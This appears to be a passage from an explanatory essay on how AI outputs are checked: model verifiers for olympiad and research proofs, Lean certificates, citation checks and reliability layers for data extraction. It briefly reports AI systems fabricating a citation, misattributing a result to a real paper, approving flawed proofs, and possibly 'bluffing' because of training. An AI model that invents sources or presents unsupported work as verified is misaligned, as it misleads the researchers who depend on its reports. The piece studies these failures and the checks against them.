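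A system can check mathematical proofs with a model or a formal proof checker. Model-based checking is not external in the sense used here, but it has produced strong results. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang's system in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models.

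The model first writes a solution, then reviews and improves it. The second step also gives the model more room to think, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens at a time and nearly always used them all on the first draft. The same model then acts as a verifier, with instructions to find problems but not fix them. It checks the proof step by step and lists critical errors, such as a false calculation, and gaps, where a step may be true but lacks justification. An optional review removes mistaken complaints. The model then revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five checks, and gives up on it if serious problems persist.

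The research group MathArena ran the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. The system scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd. The comparison did not control for compute, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from checking and how much from more thinking.

Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rates. In their experience, it seldom misses a critical error, and running it again usually catches one that it missed. If each check misses 28% of wrong proofs and the misses are independent, only about 0.2% of wrong proofs would pass five checks. But if that 28% consists of 10% with a flaw the verifier can't detect and 18% that it misses by chance, about 10% would pass all five, and more checks would not bring the rate below 10%.

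Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, has a similar structure. One sub-agent generates a solution, another verifies it, and a third revises it, until the verifier approves or the system reaches a limit on attempts. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the model checks its final text separately from the reasoning that produced it, it recognises flaws it had overlooked. The paper suggests that the model may overlook them at first because training encourages it to bluff, or because a long line of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look well supported. Only the second explanation predicts that hiding the reasoning during the check will help.

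On 30 olympiad-style problems, Aletheia scored 93%, and 96% on the 29 it answered. It outperformed Deep Think at similar and larger amounts of compute, although the researchers could not control Aletheia's compute precisely. It answered fewer than 60% of PhD-level exercises and got more than 82% of those right, but its verifier had also approved the wrong answers. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the ability to admit failure "a key feature" for researchers who work with the agent, since they have to read whatever it returns.

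FirstProof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' own research, was a harder test. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent with different base models. Both answered the same six problems and returned nothing on the other four. All 12 answers had passed the verifier, but only nine (75%) were right. Version A got four right and version B got five, including one that two of seven experts considered incomplete. The usual summary, that Aletheia solved six out of ten, counts the better of the two answers to each problem, which the researchers chose using their own expertise.

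These answers had also passed a second check, in which Gemini 3 Deep Think acted as a journal reviewer. This check caught one bad proof, which was a seventh answer from version B. It marked version A's proof of Problem 7 as fixable, and the model revised it, but the experts' consensus was that the solution was critically flawed. The proof used a rule about geometric spaces that holds only under certain finiteness conditions, and never showed that the space met them.

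Problem 7 also took about ten times as much computation as any earlier problem, partly because its proofs needed more rounds before the verifier accepted them. In the earlier resampling example, answers accepted after several rejections were less trustworthy than those accepted at once. The flawed proof fits that pattern, but a single case can't confirm it.

Other researchers used this proof as a test case for checking. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had difficulty stating exactly what was wrong, because counterexamples are scarce on the web. The model could also wrongly report a flaw where the proof omitted an assumption that specialists usually leave unstated. The researchers added the assumption to the text and removed a second faulty argument before testing whether their agent could find the real error.

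*QED* (2026) has a better record on a small sample. Its verifier, which doesn't share a context with the prover, accepted 17 of 214 proofs of research problems, and experts agreed with all 17. If the proofs were independent, as many as 16% of the proofs it accepts could still be wrong. We also can't tell from the experts' verdicts on the accepted proofs how many of the other 197 were right.

Errors matter more when a system builds on accepted claims. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes Danus, a system whose parallel workers share a collection of facts that a language model has reviewed. If the reviewer accepts a false lemma, every worker may use it.

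### Proofs that a program checks

To use a formal proof checker such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a language where every expression has one exact meaning. A small program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so a persuasive style has no effect on the result. Lean would not have accepted the rule in the flawed proof of Problem 7 until the author supplied the missing finiteness conditions. A false step can get through only if the checker has a fault or someone has added an unproved assumption to the proof. If Lean rejects a proof, that proof is incomplete or wrong, but the theorem may still be true.

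When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, but it may not mean what its readers think. For example, Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 + 5 = 5 for natural numbers, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, which makes 3 − 5 equal 0. A reader who expects ordinary arithmetic would take the statement to mean something false.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it.

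Lean's certificate removes the need to search every line of the proof for a false step, but a person still has to read the formal statement and its definitions to confirm that they express the conjecture. The conjecture is that a certain kind of formula always has a variable whose influence on the result is at least some minimum. If the formal version had allowed that minimum to become exponentially small, Lean would still have certified the proof, but the theorem would have been much weaker. Checking the statement takes far less work than checking the whole proof, but it requires someone who understands the conjecture.

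Formal checking lets people accept an AI system's results without trusting the system. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave AI systems 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem, and formally verified every solution. The systems solved some of them without human help. According to the paper, human experts have only begun to understand the solutions.

A certificate does little to help people understand a proof. When an AI system proved Erdős Problem 728 in Lean, the formal proof was hard to read, so a mathematician produced an informal version, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). ChatGPT wrote much of the text, and the mathematician checked it by hand. Lean had checked only the original proof, so the rewriting could have introduced mistakes.

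A certificate also doesn't show that a result is new, so finding earlier versions requires a search of the literature. Feng and colleagues found that one supposedly open problem, which Erdős posed in 1980, was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team.

### A source can support a false answer

Most questions have neither a test suite nor a formal statement, so the outside evidence has to come from a document. A citation check compares the answer with the cited passage, so its result can differ from a check against the facts. Suppose a user asks when a village post office opened. The postal archive records the correct year, 1881, but a local history mistakenly gives 1887. A check against the local history would accept 1887 and reject 1881.

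| Answer | Cited passage | Passage supports the answer | Answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881 | Archive: "opened in 1881" | Yes | Yes |
| 1887 | Local history: "opened in 1887" | Yes | No |
| 1881 | A web page that mentions the post office without a date | No | Yes |
| 1887 | Archive: "opened in 1881" | No | No |

A perfect citation check would pass the false answer in the second row and reject the true one in the third. If 95% of the claims that sources support are true, 5% of the claims the check passes will be false. A second source helps only if it has a different origin, so three websites that copied the local history add no evidence for 1887.

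Access to sources changed the kind of citation errors Aletheia made. Without web search, the model invented a paper, including its authors, journal and page numbers, to support a claim about knots. Feng and colleagues found that internet access alone was not enough to fix this, but that training the model to use search greatly reduced such inventions. The remaining errors were subtler. In one answer, the model cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" that the paper does not contain. A program that only looks up titles would miss this error, because finding it requires reading the paper.

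Tools help less where the model rarely makes mistakes. Letting Aletheia run Python code barely reduced its calculation errors, probably because Gemini was already good at those calculations.

A check against sources is only partly external if another language model reads them. *stop asking large language models to verify large language*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a second model can misread the source, accept an invented citation or see support that the document does not provide. A program can reliably check whether a quoted sentence appears on a page, but not whether the next paragraph retracts it. It helps to have the program confirm that the document and the quotation exist, and a model or a person judge what the passage means.

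### Looking up an answer instead of checking it

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, compared six kinds of check that developers can stack on a system that extracts records. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records, which makes the remaining ones more trustworthy but doesn't repair any. Fixed, rule-based checks did better than paid models, and the quality of the first extraction limited how well the whole system could perform.

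InfoQ therefore recommends tracking yield rather than raw accuracy. A check that withholds some right records along with the wrong ones can raise accuracy even though the system delivers fewer right records, as in the first section's example.

These results come from one kind of work. Voting corrects answers on maths problems, as earlier sections showed, because different runs often make different mistakes. But when a model extracts a figure from a document, a smudged digit or a confusing table may mislead every run in the same way.

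InfoQ also advises developers to replace generation with a lookup where they can. If a company already has a table of product codes, a program can retrieve the code for a given product, so the model can't invent one. The lookup can still return the wrong code if the table contains an error or the model passes the wrong name. For example, if the model reads "Model 12" as "Model 21", the program will return a real code for the wrong product.
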